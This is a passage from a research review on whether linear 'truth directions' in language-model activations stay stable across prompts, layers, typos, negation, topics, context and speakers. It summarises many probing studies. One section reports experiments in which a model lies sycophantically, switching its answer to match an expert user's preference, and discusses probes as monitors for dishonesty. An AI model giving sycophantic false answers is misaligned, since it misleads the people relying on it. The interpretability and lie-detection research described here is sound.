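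Control experiments suggest that much of the change in direction comes from reading the activation at a point where the model is about to reply, and that the request for a judgement adds to it. Ending the prompt with a full stop instead of a colon made little difference. Keeping the question but dropping "Answer:" gave a direction close to the one for bare statements. Replacing the question with "Read the following sentence" or the nonsense phrase "Green table running bright", but keeping "Answer:", still moved the direction away from the bare-statement one, but less than a request to judge the statement did. These neutral prompts did not improve transfer between tasks.

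### Layers and counting

The choice of layer can matter as much as the prompt. From layer 4 onwards, a probe fitted on single facts separated other single facts almost perfectly. But from layer 4 to layer 10, the same probe had an AUROC close to 0 on negated facts, so it scored nearly every false negated statement above the true ones. An early probe might only detect that "Paris" and "France" go together, as they do in true plain statements and false negated ones. Poulis and colleagues attribute the reversal to a direction whose relation to truth depends on whether the sentence contains "not". In the middle layers, the probe worked on both kinds of sentence.

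For facts, the directions from later layers were also more similar to one another than those from early layers, which suggests that the model's representation becomes more stable. Arithmetic probes became accurate only at much later layers, and the directions for arithmetic and longer counting tasks converged less. No single layer was best for all nine tasks.

Neither a better layer nor an instruction fixed the failure on the counting tasks. On five-city counts, a probe fitted on two-city counts had an AUROC of 0.57, while one fitted on five-city counts reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained usable information that the first probe missed. Accuracy dropped as soon as the list grew from two cities to three. With two cities, the model may check each one as it would for two separate facts, but a longer list requires counting.

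The probe's truth direction also accounted for much less of the variance in activations on the harder tasks. At layer 25 it accounted for 17% for single facts and 29% for paired facts, but only about 1% for one-operation arithmetic and five-city counting. A method that looks for high-variance directions would probably miss the truth direction on those harder tasks, even if it were perfectly stable.

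Poulis and colleagues did not analyse the models' answers, so these results do not show how well the models could count. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so sentence length may contribute to the loss.

### Typos, punctuation and word order

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered the statements themselves rather than the instructions. They made one to five random character changes, inserted stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, rearranged sentences into Yoda's word order from *Star Wars*, negated them, or translated them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models on four datasets and trained more than 2,000 probes.

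Each probe was fitted and tested on text with the same alteration, so the experiment measures whether true and false statements remain linearly separable, not whether the direction learned from the original text still separates them. If a new probe fails on altered text, that direction is unlikely to work there either, but it may also fail where a new probe succeeds.

On simple true-or-false statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B started with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and became steadily less accurate as the text became less like ordinary English. Haller and colleagues measured this unfamiliarity by perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text hard to predict. They then fitted a line relating AUROC to perplexity. A more negative slope means that performance fell faster:

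| Model | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |

The last column compares the probabilities of the model's two possible replies when it is asked, after six worked examples, whether the statement is correct. A flat slope does not always indicate robustness, because a probe that starts with low accuracy has little to lose. Haller and colleagues left an even smaller Llama model out of their comparison of sizes for this reason, as its non-linear probe started at 0.59.

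The largest Llama model's knowledge may be less brittle than its probe results suggest. Its probes deteriorated fastest, but its answers held up better than those of the smaller Llama models, so it could evidently still use much of the information that the probes were losing. The probes may have been applied to the wrong layer, since Haller and colleagues chose the best layer for the original statements and kept it for the altered ones. If typos cause a fact to be identified in a later layer, this procedure will underestimate what later layers contain.

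Some alterations may also violate premise 1. For example, randomly changing a letter can turn a name into a different name or into nonsense. But on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the decline was about as steep for questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly as for the full set, so it was not limited to questions the model found difficult.

Stability also varied by subject. A non-linear probe on that model started at 0.91 for marketing, with a slope of −0.79, and at 0.83 for world history, with a slope of −2.04. The history items were on average almost nine times as long as the marketing items, which may explain part of the difference. Familiarity did not explain it well, since the probe's performance deteriorated faster on some subjects with more predictable text.

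Once Haller and colleagues refitted their probes, negation did not hurt performance. This is compatible with the reversal that Poulis and colleagues found, because a new probe can learn the reversed relation. Haller and colleagues also probed the same Llama model at later layers than those where the reversal occurred. Translation hurt performance more than the small change in perplexity would predict, so unfamiliar text cannot be the whole explanation.

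Haller and colleagues left ordinary paraphrases out of this experiment because they considered them hard to generate reliably. Other studies have tested whether the direction is invariant by applying frozen probes to paraphrases, and their results disagree sharply. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes fitted on original answers had an AUROC of 0.926 on paraphrased answers to new questions, though the paraphrases only added an opening phrase. The "honesty direction" in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* failed even on the mildest rewording, which changed only individual words, with an AUROC of 0.59 on Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers had fine-tuned their models on incorrect responses, so the direction may reflect that training more than truth in general.

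### When context should change the reading

Adding a sentence before a statement is a less clear-cut test, because the sentence may be evidence for or against the statement. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, separated relevant from irrelevant context. They gave Llama 2 and OLMo models a hypothesis, such as an answer to a school science question, preceded by premises that supported or contradicted it. In other versions they declared the premises incorrect, substituted unrelated ones, replaced their characters at random, or removed them. They compared the probabilities that a probe assigned to the same hypothesis across these versions to measure how stable the probe's reading was.

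For science questions on Llama-2-7B, logistic regression gave these average probabilities:

| Premises | Probe fitted without premises: supported hypothesis | Same probe: contradicted hypothesis | Probe fitted with premises: supported hypothesis | Same probe: contradicted hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared correct | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Declared incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

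Whether these changes are errors depends on what the probe is supposed to measure. In a second dataset, the hypotheses described a picture that the model was not given, so the premise was the only evidence and the probability should change with it. Science facts are true regardless of the premise. If a model is already confident that New York has its shortest days in December, the premise that the city lies in the northern hemisphere should have little effect. If the model is unsure, the premise should raise a measure of its confidence, even though the fact is the same.

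Random characters should have no effect in either case. Yet on average they changed the reading of the probe fitted without premises 1.04 times as much as the real premises did, and unrelated premises changed it 0.90 times as much. For the probe fitted with premises, the ratios were 0.52 and 0.58. These ratios may be lower partly because the real premises had a larger effect on that probe. The results clearly violate reading invariance, though direction invariance could still hold.

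When a prompt declares a premise incorrect, a model might follow the declaration or rely on what it learned about the premise in training. In the later layers of OLMo, the instruction-tuned version leaned more towards accepting what the text asserted, so a reading from such a model could reflect both its training and the text. Schouten and colleagues also moved the model's representation of a premise along the probe's direction, and the probability of the hypothesis changed as expected, by up to about ten percentage points. The direction therefore seems to play some part in the model's inferences from context, despite its sensitivity to irrelevant text.

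In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how the direction itself changes with context. They instructed four models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, to support or refute statements, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true response, then measured the angle between the vector obtained with the passage and the one obtained without it. The two vectors were nearly at right angles in the early layers, and the angle shrank in the middle layers. In the later layers the angle either levelled off or grew again, and it never reached zero.

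Passages that contradicted a model's stored knowledge changed the truth direction more than passages that agreed with that knowledge. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a contradictory passage turned the direction 13 to 22 degrees further than various kinds of random text did. A passage that agreed turned it 7 to 10 degrees less than grammatical nonsense, random Wikipedia paragraphs or passages about other statements did. In the two smallest models, random text often turned the direction at least as far as relevant text.

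The angle doesn't depend on which statements are true, so it doesn't test whether the truth direction is invariant. For a true statement, the vector is the "support" activation minus the "refute" activation, and for a false one it is the reverse. Changing a statement's label would reverse both vectors and leave the angle between them the same. The angle measures how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a claim. That difference may involve the model's view of the claim, but it may also consist mostly of preparation to follow the instruction.

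### Does the model compute truth only when asked?

A defender of premise 2 can accept these results and still believe in a stable truth feature. Perhaps a model evaluates a statement only when asked to, or completes the evaluation only at a certain depth. A probe on a bare statement or an early layer would then find something else, such as whether a city and a country usually appear together. Comparing that probe with one on a later layer or an explicit question would compare two different features.

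Poulis and colleagues' finding that different instructions lead to similar directions fits this reply, as does the improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. Haller and colleagues found that the probes deteriorated in the largest Llama model while its answers were more robust. This also fits, because they questioned the model to get its answers but recorded its activations without questioning it.

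But "only when asked" is too strong. Probes on bare statements were almost perfect on simple facts, and adding the question hardly changed the direction until "Answer:" followed it. It would be more accurate to say that the model puts its evaluation into a common form when it is about to answer. However, a probe at that point might detect the answer the model is going to give rather than the truth. The two match whenever the model judges a statement correctly, so those statements can't show which one the probe tracks. In Mallen and colleagues' quirky models, probes on later layers sometimes tracked the false answer. The similar directions under Poulis and colleagues' instructions could therefore come from a shared truth feature or from shared preparation for a reply.

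The claim about depth is better supported for negation, where the reversal disappears by the middle layers, than for added context. Schouten and colleagues found no layer at which a probe was both more accurate than chance and insensitive to the premises. Where a suitable layer does exist, it differs between facts and arithmetic, and researchers have used labels to find it. Someone without labels would need another way to choose both the layer and the prompt, a difficulty Farquhar and colleagues raised with their Professor Smith example.

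A direct test would paraphrase the statements while keeping the question fixed, and apply one frozen probe at each layer. It would use a model that sometimes gives answers it could identify as false. Haller and colleagues came closest to the paraphrasing step when they placed altered statements under a fixed question, but there they recorded the model's answers and not its activations.

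## Does one truth direction cover different topics and kinds of truth?

Changing the topic changes the claims, so it can test direction and predictor invariance but not reading invariance. Some researchers report a universal truth direction, while others find a different one for each task. They disagree partly because some measure whether a simple statement is true, others whether a model's own answer is correct, and others whether the model is being honest.

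### From number comparisons to Spanish words

After Levinstein and Herrmann showed that truth probes could fail on negated sentences, Marks and Tegmark (2023) ran a more controlled test in *The Geometry of Truth*. They used only simple, uncontroversial statements about city locations, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, which a model was very likely to understand. They read activations from three LLaMA-2 models, usually at the full stop ending each statement.

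In the two larger models (13 and 70 billion parameters), every type of probe fitted on number comparisons, such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", correctly classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'". The two topics share little vocabulary. Probes transferred less well in the smallest model, where statements clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty".

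The truth probes must have used something other than the probability of the text. True statements are often more probable than false ones, but the relation reverses for negated statements. For example, the largest model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". Truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89 among negated statements about Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark fitted a probe to distinguish likely from unlikely endings of non-factual text, and it did worse than chance on negated statements like these.

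They might still have used the wording. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked this by training classifiers on the letters and words of the same statements, without any language model. Within most of the datasets, wording alone gave accuracy close to chance. For the number comparisons, however, it gave 97% to 99%, presumably because a statement that begins "Ninety-five is larger than" is nearly always true. A high score within those two datasets therefore says little about the model. The transfer results hold up much better:

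| Fitted on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, 13B model | Probe, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number comparisons | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated Spanish translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |

Garg's check rules out clues in the text, but not other kinds of knowledge about the text. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" using simple, uncontroversial statements.

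In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism that could lead a model trained to predict text to represent truth in the same way for different topics. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, then judging the earlier statements helps to predict the later ones. They trained a one-layer network on data with this property, and it first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line. The mechanism gives some reason to expect a shared feature, but their model is too simple to show whether one would extend across many kinds of fact.

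### What the word "not" does

Marks and Tegmark found that the angle between the truth directions for plain and negated statements changes from layer to layer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and aligned in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model represents both truth and how closely words such as "Paris" and "France" are associated, and that this association may mislead probes on early layers when statements are negated.

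Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a model with two directions. A statement's score on the general direction depends only on whether it is true. Its score on the polarity-dependent direction also depends on whether it contains a negation. Write τ for truth (1 for true, −1 for false) and p for polarity (1 for affirmative, −1 for negated). The general score is then proportional to τ, and the polarity-dependent score to τ × p:

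| Statement | τ | p | General score | Polarity-dependent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Madrid is in Portugal | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Madrid is not in Portugal | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The last column matches Marks and Tegmark's association feature. Paris goes with France whether or not the sentence denies it.

A little arithmetic shows how a probe can fail on negated statements even though a general direction exists. Suppose that the two directions are perpendicular and that the polarity-dependent feature is a times as large as the general one. True affirmative statements then have the activation (1, a) and false ones (−1, −a). Subtracting the two averages gives a probe along (1, a). A true negated statement has the activation (1, −a), so its score is

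1 × 1 + a × (−a) = 1 − a².

If a is 0.5, the score is 0.75 and the probe works. If a is 1, every negated statement scores 0. If a is 2, true negated statements score −3 and false ones 3, so the probe reverses them. The reversal that Poulis and colleagues found in early layers would correspond to a large a that decreases in later layers.

Fitting the truth direction on equal numbers of plain and negated statements solves the problem, because the polarity-dependent scores cancel in the averages and only the general direction remains. This would explain why Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred better when fitted on statements together with their opposites.

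*Truth is Universal* also introduces a classifier based on these ideas, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how it works. The classifier uses least squares to find a general direction that predicts truth in both affirmative and negated statements, and logistic regression to find another that predicts whether a statement is negated. It then combines the scores along the two directions. The second score in effect shifts the threshold for negated statements, so the general direction does not have to provide predictor invariance on its own.

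According to its author's summary, the classifier in *Truth is Universal* detected lies in realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy after training only on simple statements, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS. However, *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that truth directions carried over well between short conversations that ended on a lie, but poorly to longer ones.

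A reader of the summary asked whether the general direction might be a combination of other features rather than a basic one, and so might fail on, say, French text. The author replied that ruling this out would require testing every possible change in the data. The direction had worked on new topics, new types of statement and different final punctuation, but the author agreed that many more tests were needed.

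### Is the model or the probe to blame?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that probes fail on negated statements because the models are weaker, not because the probes are poor. They fitted four types of probe on affirmative statements about each of six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B, and all six in its instruction-tuned version. The choice of probe made little difference in the more capable models.

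Success here only required an AUROC above 0.5, so it does not imply a usable classifier. The choice of layer may also have affected the results. Bao and colleagues chose each model's layer by how clearly it separated true and false statements, but in Llama-2-7B only one topic showed a clear peak. In the 13-billion-parameter model they used layer 13. A later layer might have given better results, because Marks and Tegmark had found the directions for cities and negated cities at right angles in nearby layer 12.

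Bao and colleagues' other tests are more favourable to a shared direction. Probes fitted on single statements, both plain and negated, also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", although they did less well with "or" on some topics. The researchers also checked that the probes were not creating the separation themselves. When they replaced the trained weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones, the AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

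### Training on more than 40 datasets

Many researchers have fitted truth probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a logistic regression probe fitted on TruthfulQA was 82% accurate on new questions from that dataset but averaged only 54% on eight others. A probe based on the difference between average activations on true and false statements fell from 77% to 51%.

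The style of TruthfulQA's answers may contribute to this. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) points out that the true answers tend to be longer and more hedged, and more often open with a negation. A probe can learn these differences in style instead of truth, and they may not hold in other datasets.

Liu and colleagues then fitted probes on 41 datasets from 14 types of task and tested them on eight datasets from three other types (short factual answers, summaries and sentence completion). With Llama-2-7B-chat, accuracy averaged 69% for logistic regression and 70% for the difference of averages, compared with 65% for asking the model to judge the answers. The best result was 77%, with Mistral-7B. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800.

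This is good evidence for shared information about truth, because the test tasks were absent from training. But the shared information seems incomplete, since logistic regression improved from 69% to 79% when Liu and colleagues added training examples from the test datasets. Their probes also combined the outputs of attention heads (components within a layer) from several layers, so they did not find a single direction at one layer.

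### Separate directions for separate tasks

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They had models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics, and used another language model to judge each answer. For each dataset, they fitted a probe to predict whether an answer was correct.

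In their main experiment, with Qwen 2.5 7B, probes transferred between some general-knowledge datasets, but the biology and mathematics probes mostly did not transfer. Most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is well short of orthogonal. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports lower similarities between the directions for three question sets in five models, with none above 0.31 and most below 0.17.

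In their most important test, Azizian and colleagues fitted a probe on six tasks and applied it to the seventh. It did substantially worse than a probe fitted on the seventh task itself. No weighted sum of the six separate probes did as well either, and a more complex system of 16 small neural networks didn't help. Thresholds were also unreliable. On the held-out task, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and 69% or more in a fifth of cases.

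These results contradict Marks and Tegmark's less than they seem to. A statement such as "Paris is in France" tests whether the model represents the truth of a fact it has learned. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem may come from a slip that the model has not detected, in which case it may not represent the answer as false. A probe could still predict errors from signs of difficulty, which would vary between tasks. So Azizian and colleagues show that detecting errors depends on the task, but they do not establish that a model represents learned facts differently in each task.

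Some of the failed transfer may also come from the labels. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, note that correct answers may differ from wrong ones in length or phrasing. To keep the probe from relying on these differences, they add the word "True" or "False" after each answer and have the probe predict whether the added word is right. Every combination of correct or wrong answer and "True" or "False" appears equally often, so the length of an answer no longer helps predict the label.

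They fitted probes on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and tested them on two other question sets, using three small models. The new labels gave a higher AUROC than ordinary ones in five of six comparisons. The largest gain was from 0.54 to 0.65, and the best result was 0.74. Part of the improvement may come from reading the activation at the added word instead of at the end of the answer.

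Bhandari and colleagues also conclude that a single linear direction misses part of the signal, because small neural networks beat linear probes in five of the six tests. But their task favors neural networks, since whether "True" or "False" is right depends on the combination of the answer and the added word. If the model represents the answer's correctness and the added word along separate directions, but doesn't represent whether they agree, a neural network can compute the agreement and a linear probe cannot. The neural networks could therefore do better even if correctness itself lies along a single direction.

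### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues) proposes that a model has some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. A probe fitted on a single domain may mix all of them and therefore fail in other domains, even though a general direction exists.

Their main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They began with five kinds of truth:

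- definitional: "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical: "Water boils at 100°C at sea level"
- logical: "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C"
- fictional: "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical: correct judgements of whether an action is wrong

Probes fitted on any one of these transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe fitted on definitional truth reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical truth. The five datasets cover a much wider range than cities and Spanish words, but a language model wrote most of the statements, both true and false, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced subtle clues. A wording-only check like Garg's would show whether such clues carry over between the datasets.

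They then tested two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics, then asked again with an introduction from an expert user who preferred a particular answer. If the model had first chosen A but switched to D because the user preferred D, they counted D as a lie. In the matching honest case, the user preferred A and the model kept its answer. The model agreed with the user in both cases, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting agreement.

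For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt was "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". A user who gives this prompt expects false statements, so Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies.

Probes fitted on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on these two datasets. But a single probe fitted on all the domains, including three earlier tests of deception, performed well on every one. The researchers conclude that a general truth direction exists, and that the first probes failed to transfer because they didn't find it.

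The two failures need different explanations. In the sycophancy test, the model may sometimes have believed the expert. It changed its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it had been confident. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only the questions on which the model had been confident, or only those it had first answered correctly. But neither filter shows what the model believed after reading the introduction. If it had changed its mind, a probe that tracked belief would correctly report no lie.

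Training after the initial text-prediction stage also affects how well probes transfer. In the 70-billion-parameter model without this further training, probes fitted on the other kinds of truth reached 0.74 on sycophancy, compared with 0.62 in the chat version. The Qwen models showed a similar change only when the researchers restricted the probes' weights more strongly. Further training may have separated sycophantic lying from other falsehoods, but transfer was modest even before it.

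The expectation-inverted test is harder to interpret as a test of truth because its labels are reversed. A probe that perfectly tracked literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that perfectly tracked whether the model did as the user expected would have an AUROC of 1, so a result near 0.55 fits neither. A probe fitted on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, as one would expect if it had partly learned the reversed labels.

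The joint probe has to classify "Paris is in France" as honest after "Please tell me a fact", but as a lie after the instruction to pretend. The better it does on both, the less its output can depend on whether the claim is true. Such a direction may be useful for detecting dishonesty, but it should fail a test for readings that stay the same across prompts.

### A cosine that allows for the data

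The angle between two directions turned out to be a poor guide to transfer in Azizian and colleagues' experiments. Ying and colleagues explain why. Activations vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along most others. Two probes may differ mainly in directions along which the data barely vary, and this has little effect on their scores. Their alternative, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it. For probes a and b, it is

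aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) × √(bᵀΣb)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations.

Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated entries, the first with variance 100 and the second with variance 1. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so their ordinary cosine is 0. Their weighted cosine is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1), or 0.98, because the first entry accounts for most of the variance in both probes' scores.

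Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC after transfer (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The formula makes this close fit less surprising. The expression aᵀΣb is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data, and dividing by the other two terms turns it into their correlation. One of the probes already works almost perfectly on the test domain, so if the transferred probe's scores agree closely with that probe's scores, the transferred probe must work well too.

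The weighted cosine is still useful because it shows that a low ordinary cosine is weak evidence for separate representations of truth. But Azizian and colleagues' probes also performed badly on new tasks, and the weighted cosine doesn't overturn that direct evidence. It also can't predict transfer to a domain without labels, because computing it requires a probe fitted to labeled data from that domain.

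### Removing directions one by one

Ying and colleagues used two erasure experiments to look for directions that differ in generality. In the first, they fitted a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and fitted another probe on what remained. Repeating this gave five perpendicular directions that each worked well across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical truth to 100% on insider trading, one of the deception tests.

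They then removed these general directions, and those shared by groups of domains, and fitted new probes on one domain at a time. Most of these probes performed well on their own domain but close to chance on the others. Each domain therefore also has its own information, which an ordinary probe might include along with the general part.

The second experiment used LEACE, the method for removing a label from activations, to erase one kind of truth at a time. Probes could no longer detect the erased kind, but new probes fitted on the remaining kinds still performed almost perfectly. If a single direction had carried all the information about truth, erasing it would have made every probe fail. Some of the new probes transferred to certain domains but not to others, which suggests that some directions are shared by only some of the domains.

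An appendix estimates how much of the information each possible group of domains shares. In the best fit, most of the information was shared within groups of three to six domains, and little was common to all domains or specific to one. The result depends on the fitting method, which favours explanations with few groups. Still, it fits a set of directions that each cover some domains better than a spectrum with a prominent general direction at one end. A probe could work in every domain by combining several of these partly shared directions.

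Even if the general directions track truth, requiring a direction to transfer across all domains cannot identify a single truth direction. Five perpendicular directions meet that requirement, and mixtures of them may meet it too.

### Does the model use the general direction?

Marks and Tegmark tested whether a LLaMA-2 model uses a probe's direction by shifting activations along it while the model judged Spanish translations. A score of 0 meant no change, and 1 meant the model judged false statements true as confidently as it normally judged true ones, or the reverse. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction given by the difference between average activations for true and false statements about cities, both plain and negated, scored 0.85 for making false statements seem true and 0.97 for the reverse. Directions from logistic regression scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although they classified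 the translations about as accurately.

Ying and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,024 factual questions and compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Relative to no intervention, steering along the domain-specific directions raised the ratio of correct to wrong by about 5% on average. Steering along the general direction lowered it by about 7%, because it made both answers more probable but raised the wrong answer's probability proportionally more.

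These effects are small, and the test was about factual recall. The general direction also had to cover sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, and that only the specific ones influence the output. The general direction would then be useful for monitoring but weaker evidence that the model has a single concept of truth.

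### What a successful joint fit can prove

Ying and colleagues are right that failed transfer does not prove a general direction is absent. In the arithmetic for negation with a equal to 1, for example, a probe fitted on plain statements assigns 0 to every negated statement, even though the general direction perfectly separates true from false statements of both kinds.

The converse inference is weaker. Suppose a model represents truth about cities along one direction and truth about arithmetic along another, perpendicular one:

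| Topic | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Arithmetic | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |

Neither topic's probe transfers to the other. Yet a probe along (1, 1) gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one −1. A probe trained on both topics together would find this direction and succeed on both, although the model uses a separate code for each. The same probe would fail on a third topic whose truth direction is perpendicular to the first two.

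Azizian and colleagues' results resemble this example. One probe fitted on all seven tasks worked nearly as well as seven separate probes, and the sum of the separate probes worked about as well as the joint one. The researchers take this as evidence that the directions hardly overlap. So the kind of probe success that Ying and colleagues cite as evidence for a general direction also occurs in data that others cite as evidence against one.

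Testing on a domain left out of the fit can help distinguish the two explanations. Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe only on new examples from domains it had already seen. They did test their single-domain probes on new domains, and those results suggest that the five kinds of truth are closely related. Liu and colleagues achieved about 70% accuracy on new tasks, which suggests that models represent the correctness of answers in partly the same way across tasks, but Azizian and colleagues found little generalization beyond closely related tasks. The evidence for a common direction is therefore good for simple statements that a model understands, but much weaker for errors in its own answers and for sycophancy.

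### Finding the direction without labels

Even a direction that passed such a test might be hard to find without labels. Ying and colleagues needed labels from every domain to fit their joint probe. When they plotted the activations along the directions of greatest variance, true and false statements were mixed together. Azizian and colleagues' plots showed clusters mainly by task and only secondarily by whether the answer was right. A search that favours prominent features would probably find the topic first. Comparing the two halves of a contrast pair removes much of the difference between topics, but the resulting direction could still be specific to the topics in the data.

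Marks and Tegmark got more encouraging results when they gave CCS pairs made of a statement and its negation, without saying which was true. In the larger models, the resulting probes transferred about as well as probes fitted with labels. The choice of pairs probably helped, because "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" have opposite truth values but the same association between city and country. A probe that detected only this association would fail the consistency test. Marks and Tegmark knew which distractor to hold constant, and their statements varied in little else. More varied data could contain many more unstable features to exclude, and the theorems about IRM require more environments than unstable dimensions, even with labels.

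## Does the truth reading stay fixed when the speaker changes?

Rewording a claim can't reveal that a feature represents somebody's opinion rather than the truth. If Alice believes a claim, she normally still believes it when somebody rewords or translates it, and she doesn't also accept its negation. A search without labels can't identify her errors, but it can detect that two speakers disagree, so changing the speaker is the most informative test for the invariance argument.

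Models probably have many features of this kind. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model could better predict text on the internet if it represented what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

Switching the speaker from Alice to Bob will change a feature that tracks the current speaker's beliefs, but it may not change one that tracks Alice's beliefs, because she keeps her opinions while Bob is talking. To rule out that a feature tracks Alice's opinion, a researcher has to vary her opinion of the same claim. Some experiments do this by mentioning an opinion in the prompt, or by telling a story in which a character misses something that happens. Others have the model itself play a person with false beliefs.

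### Alice's opinions

In the film-review experiment, the prompt stated Alice's opinion and then asked "What do you think?" One half of the contrast pair ended with "I think it is positive" and the other with "I think it is negative". On Chinchilla, CCS found her opinion consistently, whereas only some of its runs had found "Banana" and "Shed". The activations formed groups by her opinion and, within each group, by the review's sentiment. T5-FLAN-XXL gave an equally clear result only when the prompt stated her opinion several times in different words.

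This doesn't prove that Chinchilla represents what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe might only detect whether the word Alice says matches the word at the end of the text. If she says "positive", for example, only the text ending in "positive" matches. A feature for matching words would therefore sort the reviews exactly as a feature for her belief would. An invariance search could reject either feature without distinguishing them, because reversing her opinion would change both.

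In another experiment, the task was to choose the topic of a short text. The prompt began with worked examples that Alice had answered, but it did not include her opinion on the test text. In the modified version, she answered the examples correctly unless the topic was a company, in which case she always answered wrongly because she disliked capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. Almost half of the CCS runs predicted Alice's wrong answer for these texts, while CCS did well on the other topics. The top principal component and k-means remained accurate, although the activations also formed clusters that a search could have used to find her answers.

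Word matching can't explain this result, since there was no stated opinion to match. But a model that continues the pattern in the examples would also predict the wrong answer for companies, so the probe may have tracked the predicted answer rather than a belief. Farquhar and colleagues accept that they don't know whether their features represent a character's beliefs.

### Does Noor know which milk is in the pitcher?

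Stories about mistaken characters provide a cleaner comparison, because the facts can stay the same while a belief changes. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker then replaces it with almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or does not. After each story comes a statement about the milk, which has one label for what an all-knowing observer would believe and another for what Noor would believe:

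| Story | Statement | All-knowing observer | Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | true | true |
| | The pitcher contains oat milk | false | false |
| Noor misses the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | true | false |
| | The pitcher contains oat milk | false | true |

Using both versions of the story avoids aliasing, because knowing one label then gives no information about the other.

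Zhu and colleagues fitted a separate linear probe to each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct. Probes on many heads, across most of the layers, accurately recovered the all-knowing view. Probes for the character's belief did no better than chance on most heads, but exceeded 80% accuracy on a group of heads in the middle layers. Some heads carried enough information to recover both labels at once.

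These representations affect the model's answers. When the character had missed the change, Mistral answered only 33% of questions about the character's belief correctly. Zhu and colleagues then shifted its activations along a direction for false claims that the character believes. Accuracy rose to 66%, but it fell from 95% to 85% on stories where the character had seen the change. Shifting along a random direction had almost no effect.

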